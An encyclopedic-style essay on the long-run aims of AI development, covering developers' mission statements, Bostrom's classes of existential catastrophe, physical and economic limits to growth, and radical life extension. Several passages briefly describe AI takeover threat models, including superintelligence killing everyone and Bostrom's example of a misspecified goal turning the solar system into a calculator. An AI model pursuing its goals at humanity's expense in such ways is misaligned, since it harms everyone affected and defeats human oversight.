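# Immortality, Extinction and the End of Technological Progress: The Long-Run Goals of Advanced AI Development

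## What the debate over the goal of AI is about

The long-run goal of artificial intelligence (AI) development is the state of the world that people want advanced AI to bring about. Developers, investors, scientists, philosophers and campaigners disagree about what it should be. Some hope AI will end ageing, some would accept AI replacing humanity, some want to stop development before machines surpass people, and some would postpone choosing a final goal until the world is safer. Moral philosophy and economics matter to the dispute as much as computer science does, because the participants disagree about what a good future contains and how much danger is worth accepting to reach it.

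In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) would almost certainly kill everyone. They call for a global ban on advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because people now alive are on course to die within decades and superintelligence might change that.

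Both claims can be true, because they describe different losses. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, humanity goes extinct and no later generation lives. In the future Bostrom describes, some eight billion people die one by one while their descendants carry on. Anyone who counts only the people now living will find these outcomes similar apart from the timing, but extinction is far worse if future generations also count.

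### What developers say they are building

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. On 6 September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the most capable systems are driving research progress inside the leading AI companies, and that it aims to build an automated AI researcher safely. Both claims come from companies with products to sell, but they help explain why a question once left largely to philosophers now appears in company charters.

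OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI also makes an unusual promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project has suitable values and comes close to AGI first.

OpenAI has since changed the wording of its mission statement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the changes year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that in 2024 the company cut the statement from several sentences to one, which does not mention safety. Catherina Gioino (2026), an editor at Fortune, connects the change with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company and reports concern that the company will put less weight on safety. Euronews (2026) noted that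 AGI is less prominent in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 than it was in 2018. However, a shorter mission statement is weak evidence about the company's conduct, and the 2026 principles include commitments on safety.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), hopes for a world in which "everyone can have an excellent life" and power over superintelligence is held by people at large rather than a handful of companies. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki (2026) list three more specific aims: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They reject the automation of everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and they want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety work falls behind. The Decoder, a news site, finds this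 last wish awkward beside the three aims. There is a real tension, since an automated researcher would speed up the work that the organisation might need to slow. Altman and Pachocki answer that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, is itself hard research and requires help from AI.

Hassabis describes the goal more simply. Michael McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis told Stanford University's president, Jonathan Levin, about his 2010 pitch to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." On a podcast with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, Hassabis described a future of "radical abundance", according to Nick Lichtenberg (2026). Google DeepMind similarly describes technologies that could advance science and improve billions of lives, with AGI as the eventual prospect.

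In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg calls it "an open question what we will direct superintelligence towards" and proposes to let individuals decide, each with a superintelligence of their own. He contrasts this with a plan he attributes to others in the industry, in which superintelligence under central direction automates all valuable work and humanity lives on a dole of the output.

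Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits itself to the least. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the company's mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. Anthropic believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls its decision to build AI a calculated bet, because if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the front.

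Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, doubts that grand purposes explain much of what happens in the industry. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, quotes him: "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits." Hinton told Fortune that researchers have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise images or generate convincing videos, and do not start from a question about the future of humanity. He speaks from long experience but offers no survey or documents. Altman, by contrast, attributes OpenAI's habit of buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue to its belief in universal prosperity. A firm can hold such a belief and also chase quarterly results, but if Hinton is even partly right, AI may lead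 to a future that nobody in particular chose.

### Final states, stages and open-ended processes

The statements also describe different kinds of goal. Some describe a final state that supporters want to last for good, such as a world in which nobody dies of ageing, or one that AI has inherited. Others describe a stage that people want because of what it makes possible next. Others describe an open-ended process, where supporters specify how people should go on choosing and leave the results to them.

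Most developers describe intermediate stages. Anthropic's mission refers to a transition but leaves open where it should end. Hassabis wants AGI for the sake of "everything else", which has no endpoint. Altman and Pachocki describe a world after AGI in which people "collectively decide the path toward the future". Zuckerberg's proposal is closest to an open-ended process. Altman's goal of an excellent life for everyone is closer to a final state, though many different worlds would satisfy it.

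Each kind of goal has its own danger. People who build a final state have to get it right the first time, because the result may be lock-in, where values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. People who aim for a stage can reach it with no plan for what comes next. An open-ended process may lead to an outcome that no participant wanted, and some choices people make along the way may be irreversible.

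People who disagree about AI policy can even share a long-run goal. Bostrom reads Yudkowsky and Soares as favouring superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. On that reading, the ban they propose is temporary, and much of their disagreement with him is about timing and odds.

### Superintelligence and alignment

People who expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI often rely on an argument made by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and recounted in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Sceptics reply that the easiest improvements come first and that each later one takes more ability and labour to find. Bostrom concedes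 that an explosion would occur only if intelligence rose faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. OpenAI's automated researcher would automate part of this process, with people still directing it.

Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early example of how alignment might fail without malice, when a highly capable system has a badly specified goal. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

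Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome, since an AI that carried out a tyrant's wishes would be aligned. Hinton separates the risk of bad actors misusing AI, which he says is already here, from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor. Better alignment reduces only the second risk. Altman's concern about who holds power over superintelligence would remain even if every alignment problem were solved.

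### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. Bostrom arrived at the idea in 2002 when he sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning they would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

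The definition requires the harm to be permanent. A pandemic that killed 95% of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a regime that froze human development for ever would, even if nobody died early. Permanence also rules out trial and error, the usual way of learning to manage a danger, because there is no chance to apply the lesson after the first failure.

Bostrom's original classes were bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, after T. S. Eliot. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he revised them and gave them plainer names. The revised definitions depend on technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has nearly every capability that physics allows.

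| Class (2013) | Nearest class of 2002 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bang | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Crunch | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Flawed realisation | Shriek | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair |
| Subsequent ruination | Whimper | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good |

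The match is approximate because, for instance, a bang had to be fairly sudden, whereas extinction can be slow. A larger problem is that three of the four classes depend on a value judgement. Someone content with human life as it is might regard a permanent halt at today's level of technology as a success, but it would be a catastrophe under Bostrom's scheme.

### Weighing one future against another

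A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, while an impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. A fifty-year pause in AI development might make extinction less likely, but many people alive today would die of ordinary causes before it ended. That is a large loss on a person-affecting view, but it may be a small one on an impersonal view, because the generations that could follow vastly outnumber the people alive today.

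People usually compare risky options by their expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 90% chance of 200 more years of life and a 10% chance of immediate death has an expected value of 180 years, though the only possible outcomes are 200 years and none. The calculation doesn't account for whether the people exposed to the gamble agreed to it.

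Many models in this field use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard rate is constant at *h* per year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the expected survival time is 1/*h*. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the expected survival time is therefore 100 years. Individual survival times vary widely, with half of those who face this hazard dying within about 69 years and 37% living beyond 100.

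The same arithmetic applies to civilisations. A constant hazard, however small, makes the end certain eventually, but a hazard that falls fast enough leaves a chance of lasting indefinitely. If the yearly hazard were 1% for a century and then halved with every century that followed, the total over all time would be 2, and the chance of never meeting the catastrophe would be e^(−2), or about 14%. Bostrom suggested in 2009 that the real hazard might fall in a similar way, because a civilisation that had survived the creation of superintelligence could draw on the superintelligence's foresight, and settlements in other solar systems would spread the risk.

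Finally, the discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits receive less weight than earlier ones. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now has about 5% of the weight of a year of life now. Bostrom warns that a model that already includes the risk of dying should not count that risk again in the discount rate. That leaves only pure time preference, which means caring less about what happens later just because it is later.

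This preference greatly affects the value of very long lives. With a hazard rate *h* and a discount rate *r*, a life is worth 1/(*h* + *r*) discounted years. A hazard rate of 1% and a discount rate of 3% give 25 years. Eliminating death would raise this only to about 33, whereas with no discounting it would be infinite. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about medicine and AI risk and still disagree about immortality because they use different discount rates.

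### Four futures for humanity

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorted the possible long-run futures into four groups: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He defined the groups by what happens, without regard to whether it is good.

Extinction here means dying out with no successor. The estimates Bostrom collected were high. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave it at most a 50% chance of surviving this century. Bostrom himself thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25% when no time limit is set. He also cautioned that scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it, which is still true. Hinton's more recent figure, a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humans after superintelligence arrives, is also a subjective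 judgement.

In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and rebuilds without end. Bostrom thinks this pattern is unlikely to last over long periods, because its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever wiping out the species. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in either escape or extinction, the probability of the pattern continuing after fifty cycles would be about 0.5%.

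In a plateau, technology levels off permanently at or not far above its present level. Bostrom considers three possible causes. He sees no physical law that would stop development so early. Technical difficulty would have to block every route, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. The third cause is a decision to stop, which every country and every underground group would have to respect for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it might require surveillance or mind control so thorough that human life would no longer be recognisably the same. He grants that a very stable political system with such powers could make a plateau more durable than a cycle of collapses.

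Posthumanity is a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition. Bostrom's criteria for it include population size, life expectancy and control over sensory experience, and people's bodies need not change at all. He avoids calling the development that leads there "progress", because greater capability does not by definition make life better. Two of his classes of existential catastrophe, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, happen to civilisations that have already reached posthumanity.

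Bostrom argues that a lasting plateau or an endless cycle becomes less likely as the period considered gets longer, while the cumulative chances of extinction and of reaching posthumanity can only rise. This follows partly from his definitions. He defines the human condition so narrowly that almost any large and lasting change counts as leaving it, and he admits that his definition of posthumanity is vague and somewhat arbitrary.

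## Technological maturity: a point at which little is left to invent

Bostrom defines posthumanity by comparison with human life today, which leaves its boundary vague. Technological maturity is a more precise endpoint because it depends on physics. He defines a civilisation as technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

The definition concerns what a civilisation can do. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not determine how people will use it, or whether they will. Invention would not have to stop either, since a civilisation that could arrange matter in any stable way might still design something new every day using capabilities it already had.

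Superintelligence might do most of the inventing needed to reach technological maturity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could set off an explosion in productivity before 2100 and quickly lead to a technologically mature civilisation.

Growth would then follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off at technological maturity. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that maturity is desirable and stable and that the danger lies in getting there. However, two of Bostrom's classes of catastrophe, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, happen to civilisations that have reached maturity.

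### From possible to certain

Bostrom expects technological maturity because of the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, as long as research and development do not effectively cease. Research budgets can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but he thinks they don't change which ones people end up with, because better instruments and deeper understanding eventually make even a neglected technology easy to develop.

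The step from "possible" to "will be obtained" is a large one, and Bostrom describes two ways it could fail. Some capability might be consistent with physics yet so difficult that no amount of effort would reach it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, perhaps because every generation finds it repugnant, while research continues on everything else.

Bostrom argues that difficulty usually only delays a technology. If a goal takes a thousand hard steps and people can manage each one, they will reach it given enough time. To stay permanently out of reach, a technology would have to be an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, and that engineers could neither improve by trial and error nor assemble from parts they had tested separately.

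Endless effort guarantees success only if the odds of success don't shrink too fast. Suppose researchers have a 1% chance each year of achieving a capability they still lack. The chance that they fail for a thousand years in a row is about 0.004%. But if the yearly chance halves every century because the promising ideas run out, the chance that they never succeed is about 14%. The conjecture therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's claim about improving instruments. Those improvements have to outweigh the tendency for the easiest discoveries to come first, which sceptics of an intelligence explosion also stress.

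The conjecture's plausibility depends on its exact wording too. EA Forum's reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* originally followed Bostrom in referring to "important basic capabilities", but a later version refers to all the capabilities that the laws of physics allow. This broader version is much harder to believe. A small protein of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, has about 10^130 possible sequences. No civilisation could make and test them all, so it might never find a protein with some unique and useful property. This example doesn't rule out Bostrom's version if there is another route to the same basic capability. But the word "important" also makes his version hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any capability that people never obtain as unimportant.

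To work out what maturity would include, Bostrom relies on what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, in which researchers use simulations and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. This method can show that a machine is possible, but it can't identify capabilities that depend on undiscovered physics, so it gives a lower bound on what a mature civilisation could do.

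### The limits that physics sets

Known physics also sets upper bounds on technology. Nothing carries matter or information faster than light, which travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a signal that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies more than about 18 billion light years away, according to *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman (2000). They also calculated that in a little over two trillion years nobody here will be able to detect anything outside our local supercluster of galaxies.

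Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation, seen from outside, as a sphere of technology that grows at a significant fraction of the speed of light. If space expands exponentially, a sphere that grows at half the speed of light will get half as far as one that grows at the speed of light, and take in one-eighth of the volume.

Computation has its own limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The heat is unavoidable because erasure leaves one possible state where there were two, and the second law of thermodynamics requires disorder to increase by at least as much somewhere else. Colder computers can do more with the same energy.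 At 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the radiation that fills space, a joule is enough to erase about 110 times as many bits as at room temperature.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses Landauer's principle and data on today's infrastructure to calculate how many meaningful questions humanity could ask AI systems. The number is finite, but the paper mainly concludes that even if it were larger, people would still have to decide which questions are worth asking.

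The supply of usable energy is the other obvious constraint. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 20 trillion times what humanity uses, and the Milky Way has about 100 billion stars. A civilisation could get more energy by converting matter directly into it, if it learned how, and could make the supply go further by waiting for the universe to cool.

The cooling probably has a lower limit. The accelerating expansion may come from a constant energy of empty space, known as the cosmological constant. If so, as Krauss and Starkman explain, space will always contain faint radiation at a minimum temperature, which works out at about 2 × 10^−30 kelvin. Converting the galaxy's entire mass into energy and using it at that temperature would allow about 10^112 erasures. This is a rough upper estimate, and no known machine could come near it, but it is still finite.

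### Could life last for ever on finite energy?

Two decades before Krauss and Starkman, and before astronomers found that the universe's expansion was accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) was much more hopeful, arguing in *Time Without End* that life could continue for ever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that the laws of physics stay the same, that protons never decay, and that life depends on structure rather than any particular material, so it could move into whatever bodies suited a colder universe.

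Dyson proposed living ever more slowly. In his model, an organism at temperature *T* thinks at a speed proportional to *T*, and each thought uses energy proportional to *T*, so its power consumption is proportional to *T*². If the organism cools at the right rate, it can have infinitely many thoughts using a finite amount of energy. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* says that *T* must fall in proportion to *t*^(−α), where *t* is time and α is greater than 1/2 and at most 1.

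The difficulty is waste heat. As the organism's temperature *T* falls, the rate at which it can radiate heat falls as *T*³, faster than the rate at which it produces heat, so below a certain temperature it would warm up again. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The organism radiates heat all the time but is awake for only a fraction of the time, and that fraction shrinks in proportion to *T*. Subjective time then grows with the sum of *T*² over time, and energy use with the sum of *T*³. If *T* falls as *t*^(−*p*), with *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, subjective time is infinite and energy use is finite.

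With *p* = 0.4, for example, total subjective time grows as *t*^0.2, so a civilisation's total experience doubles only when the universe is 32 times as old. There is always more experience to come, but the gaps between waking periods become enormous.

Memory also has to grow, or the civilisation will eventually repeat itself. With finite matter, the civilisation can build only a finite number of digital switches, so Dyson proposed an analogue memory that stores information in the angles between objects such as stars. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, this might work because the volume occupied by the finite energy keeps growing, so there is no fixed upper limit on the entropy and hence on the memory's capacity.

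Krauss and Starkman objected to almost every part of the scheme. If there is a cosmological constant, its background radiation sets a minimum temperature, so the cooling Dyson relied on has to stop. They also argued that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever. A sleeping civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and, if it consists of a finite number of particles, will eventually break and fail to wake anyone.

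Krauss and Starkman also considered computers that use almost no energy, which are possible in principle if they run slowly enough and never erase anything. But a civilisation with limited memory has to erase old records to make room for new observations, and each erasure uses energy. It could avoid this by rearranging the same data forever, but Krauss and Starkman do not consider that life. They concluded that no finite system can perform an infinite number of computations.

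According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his scheme would not work if the accelerated expansion continued. He maintained that the core of his argument could survive Krauss and Starkman's other objections if life used analogue computers instead of digital ones. Krauss and Starkman have the stronger case on present evidence, because the acceleration has been observed and nobody has shown how to build an analogue mind that avoids their limits. But their most decisive objection depends on the energy of empty space staying constant, which astronomers have not established. They also leave open the speculative possibility of moving information into newly created universes.

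Even on this view, physical limits would allow life to last for more than 10^50 years, and perhaps 10^100. A mature civilisation would have no practical reason to worry about those limits for a very long time.

### Two per cent a year for 8,200 years

Economic growth would run into physical limits much sooner. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines the world economy continuing to grow by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. There are probably fewer than 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

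Karnofsky's limit is generous because he allows the whole galaxy. Even at the speed of light, people could travel only a small part of the way across it in 8,200 years. Changing the growth rate makes little difference to the conclusion.

| Growth of the world economy | Time until it is 10^70 times larger |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | About 16,200 years |
| 2% a year | About 8,100 years |
| 3% a year | About 5,500 years |
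| Doubling every year | About 230 years |
| Doubling every month | About 19 years |

For material output, the argument is very strong. If each dollar of output required just one atom, an economy that produces about $10^14 a year today would use up the galaxy's atoms after roughly 6,500 years of 2% growth. Energy would run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

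But economists measure the economy in value. A better medicine can be worth more than an older one while containing no more atoms, so in principle value could keep growing when material output had stopped. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, answers with a deliberately extravagant example. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Then suppose that every atom in the galaxy were a person, and that every second of every person's year were that good. Growth of 2% would produce this much value in roughly 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150, because he overstates the number of seconds in a year by a factor of ten.)

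Karnofsky says this argument makes steady growth for ten thousand years look very unlikely, though it does not prove such growth impossible. A civilisation that knew how to create so much value from each atom would probably apply the knowledge quickly and approach the limit. He therefore expects stagnation, collapse or a burst of faster growth that ends near the limit.

*This can go on pt 2* disputes this, defending a "simmer" scenario in which growth slows over the coming millennia but remains significant. It also questions how much we should trust human intuitions about such large quantities. The second point has some force. Statisticians calculate long-run growth by linking years in which people bought similar goods, and after thousands of years the result might not meaningfully measure how many times better off people are. Karnofsky avoids this problem only by assuming that 2% growth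 means 2% more of whatever is truly valuable.

His arithmetic also applies only to growth at a constant percentage. If the economy instead grew by the same absolute amount every year as it does now, it would be about 165 times larger after 8,200 years. People could keep getting richer for thousands of years, though the yearly growth rate would by then be close to 0.01%.

### Deutsch and the growth of knowledge

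Knowledge might keep growing even if the economy levelled off. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the best-known case for this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them. Good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that they would no longer account for the facts if their details were changed. In his view, each solution exposes new problems that people can solve in turn, so they will always be near the beginning of what there is to learn.

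Deutsch also holds that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. This is a weaker claim about the future than Bostrom's completion conjecture, which predicts that people will obtain the important capabilities if they keep trying. Deutsch says only that nothing except a lack of knowledge can stop them, and he denies that anyone can foresee what future knowledge will contain.

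Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different measures. Bostrom's maturity is about productivity and control over nature, both of which could reach a maximum while people kept making discoveries. Mathematics is the clearest case, since Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, finitely stated set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some mathematical questions unanswered. Dyson hoped that physics was similarly inexhaustible, with "new things happening, new information coming in, new worlds to explore". A mature civilisation could therefore have nearly perfect machines and plenty of unsolved problems. Whether those problems would give its members enough purpose is a separate question, tied to whether an endless life would be worth living.

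There are also real conflicts, including one about whether the total amount of discovery can be infinite. Gödel's theorem guarantees an endless supply of questions, but answering them takes memory and energy. If Krauss and Starkman are right, any civilisation will prove only a finite number of theorems. Deutsch suggests that people might one day use the energy of empty space to go on creating knowledge for ever, but Krauss and Starkman argue that nobody could extract useful work from that energy if it is a true cosmological constant. Physics could in principle settle this disagreement.

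Deutsch and Bostrom also differ about whether people could know they had reached maturity. A civilisation can compare its technology only with the limits in its best theories, and those theories may be wrong. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought scientists had probably established most of the great underlying principles of physics. Relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. A civilisation that declared itself mature might be making the same mistake, and Deutsch's view is a good reason for it to keep looking. But future discoveries could also reveal tighter limits, as the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating did for Dyson's scheme.

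### A good world that stops inventing

In Bostrom's scheme, a civilisation that survives but never reaches technological maturity has suffered permanent stagnation, one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe. In a thought experiment that tests whether this classification is plausible, technology advances for another ten years and then progress stops permanently. By then, doctors can cure Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease, life expectancy has risen to 95, and the population has settled at about eight billion. People live in these conditions for a billion years, with more opportunities than any earlier generation had, until the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

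About 84 million people would be born each year in this world, or about 84 quadrillion over the whole period, which is roughly 700,000 times as many people as have ever lived. It seems strange to put such a future in the same category as human extinction next year.

Someone who holds an impersonal view can still call the freeze a catastrophe because so much value is missing. A billion years is a hundred-thousandth of the time that Dyson gives the longest-lived stars, and the frozen civilisation uses the light of one star among 100 billion. If other lives elsewhere would have been equally good, nearly all the possible value is lost. The same reasoning is behind the debate over how much is lost by delaying technology. On a person-affecting view there is much less to regret, though people alive at the time of the freeze lose the chance for later medicine to extend their lives beyond about 95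 years.

*Existential risk is badly named* proposes treating extinction and stagnation separately for this reason. Preventing extinction is a priority under most ethical views, whereas how much preventing stagnation matters depends on what kind of development someone thinks desirable and how desirable they think it is. Bostrom's definition puts both losses under one name, but separating them is sensible because people can agree that the frozen world falls far short of what was possible without agreeing that it is a disaster.

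The example also assumes that humanity survives for a billion years with the technology of the near future. If the risk of extinction were one in a million per year, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−1000), or about one in 10^434. To have even a 37% chance, humanity would need to keep the average risk down to one in a billion per year, with no new defences against asteroids, diseases or its own weapons. A real freeze would probably end in extinction far earlier, so even someone who would be content with the frozen world as described has a reason to fear stagnation.

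Stagnation in Bostrom's sense must also be permanent, so a halt that people could later reverse, such as the temporary halts to AI development that some campaigners want, would not count. How bad stagnation would be also depends on when it began. If progress stopped only after people had settled around other stars, humanity would survive the end of life on Earth, and the remaining objection would be that life could have been better or more abundant.

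## Radical life extension: what is promised and what the evidence shows

Radical life extension means medicine that lets people live for centuries or longer in good health. Many people who want AI to advance quickly hope to receive it themselves. They disagree about how it would work and how much of the research AI would have to do.

### Four versions of the promise

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AI to do everything a human can do by 2029. By 2045 he expects the Singularity, when people will have merged with their machines and become a billion times more intelligent. Microscopic robots would repair the body, and most of a person's thinking would eventually happen outside the biological brain. In a heading from his latest book, quoted in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), Kurzweil predicts that "diligent people" will reach longevity escape velocity by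 around 2030. At that point, medicine would add at least one year to their remaining life expectancy each year.

Kurzweil's forecasting record is mixed. In *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker (2025) credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. But in 2009 Kurzweil said that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024, and it could not. His 2029 date for AI looks less eccentric now that Hassabis expects AGI by about 2030, but the dates Kurzweil predicts for medical advances have no comparable support.

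In *Escape Velocity*, the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) treats ageing as damage the body does to itself in staying alive. He sorts the damage into seven categories, including lost cells, mutations in mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) and waste that cells cannot clear, and proposes a therapy for each. The therapies could let damage occur as long as they removed enough of it, often enough, to keep it below the level that causes disease. De Grey thought in 2004 that effective human therapies were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100, and his plan did not depend on AI.

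In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would design experiments and direct laboratories as well as analyse data. His main prediction, quoted in McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, is that such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is open to even faster progress over a decade, but in a passage quoted by Lockwood he doubts that a century's worth could fit into one year.

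Hassabis talks about disease more than lifespan. In 2025 he told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or weeks. He was more careful in his own post about the interview, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years, Says Google DeepMind Chief*, where he wrote that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease".

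### Longevity escape velocity

Suppose someone has *L* years left to live, and medicine adds *g* years for every year that passes. Their remaining time shrinks by 1 − *g* years each year, so they live another *L*/(1 − *g*) years. A person with 20 years left lives another 20/0.7, or about 29, years if medicine adds 0.3 years per year.

| Years that medicine adds per year | How long 20 remaining years last |
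|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years |
| 0.3 | About 29 years |
| 0.5 | 40 years |
| 0.9 | 200 years |
| 1.0 or more | They never run out |

Nearly all the benefit comes when the pace of progress is near the threshold of one year of life expectancy gained per year. That pace also has to last, since medicine that sustains it for a decade and then stalls gives the patient only ten extra years. The formula also treats life expectancy as the amount of time each person has left, when it is an average over people who die at different times.

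De Grey instead defines the threshold in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year rises by about 10% with each year of age, so it doubles roughly every seven years. If medicine lowered the risk at every age by about 10% a year, a person's risk would stay roughly constant as they aged. Death rates among older people in rich countries have typically fallen by only 1% or 2% a year.

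De Grey argues that the first treatments could be modest. An extra 30% of healthy life would give the first patients about 20 years, during which researchers could develop a better treatment, and the process could then repeat. People slightly too old for the first round would gain only a few decades, while people slightly younger would never become frail. He concludes that if the 10% decline continued indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. The arithmetic holds up, but the argument rests on an assumption. Nobody has produced the first treatment, and nobody knows what would kill people at 150, so researchers cannot yet work on preventing it.

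### Ageless people would still die

Ending ageing would leave accidents, murders, infections and wars. Suppose everyone faced a constant risk of death of one in 1,400 a year, or about 0.07%, which is roughly what young adults in rich countries face now. Half of the population would die within about 970 years. One person in ten would be dead within 150 years, and about one in 36 would still be alive after 5,000. (The same risk gives the average of 1,400 years that some models of AI timing assume.)

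In 2024 Kurzweil told an audience that some of them would "absolutely" live to 500. At this risk of death, about 70% of people who didn't age would survive another 500 years, so his claim would be reasonable if ageing ended soon.

An additional risk of one in 1,000 a year that a catastrophe kills everyone would cut the median from 970 years to about 400. Someone who hopes to live for millennia therefore has a selfish reason to care about risks that might seem remote to a person with 40 years left.

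### Whole brain emulation

Kurzweil proposes backing up the brain to protect people against accidents. He says that by 2045 technology will be able to capture everything in a brain and recreate it even if a bomb destroys the body. This is called whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a brain in great detail, use the scan to model how the brain's parts affect one another, and run the model on a computer, where it should think and remember as the original did.

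No one can map the wiring of a human brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. The diagram was made from thin slices of a dead fly's brain, whereas Kurzweil expected scans of living people. He wrote in 2005 that the resolution of non-invasive scanners was doubling about every twelve months. At that rate, it would have improved about 500,000-fold by 2024. Becker reports that resolution was not appreciably better in 2024 than in 2000.

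Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain differ enormously. Kurzweil puts the upper limit at 10^19 operations per second, about ten times what the fastest supercomputers could do when Becker wrote. A 2008 study that Bostrom co-wrote suggests the true figure could easily be ten million times higher. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much detail matters. The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks told Becker that synapses and neurons vary in many ways that a model might have to include. He also fears that a nearly successful emulation might be conscious and in terrible distress.

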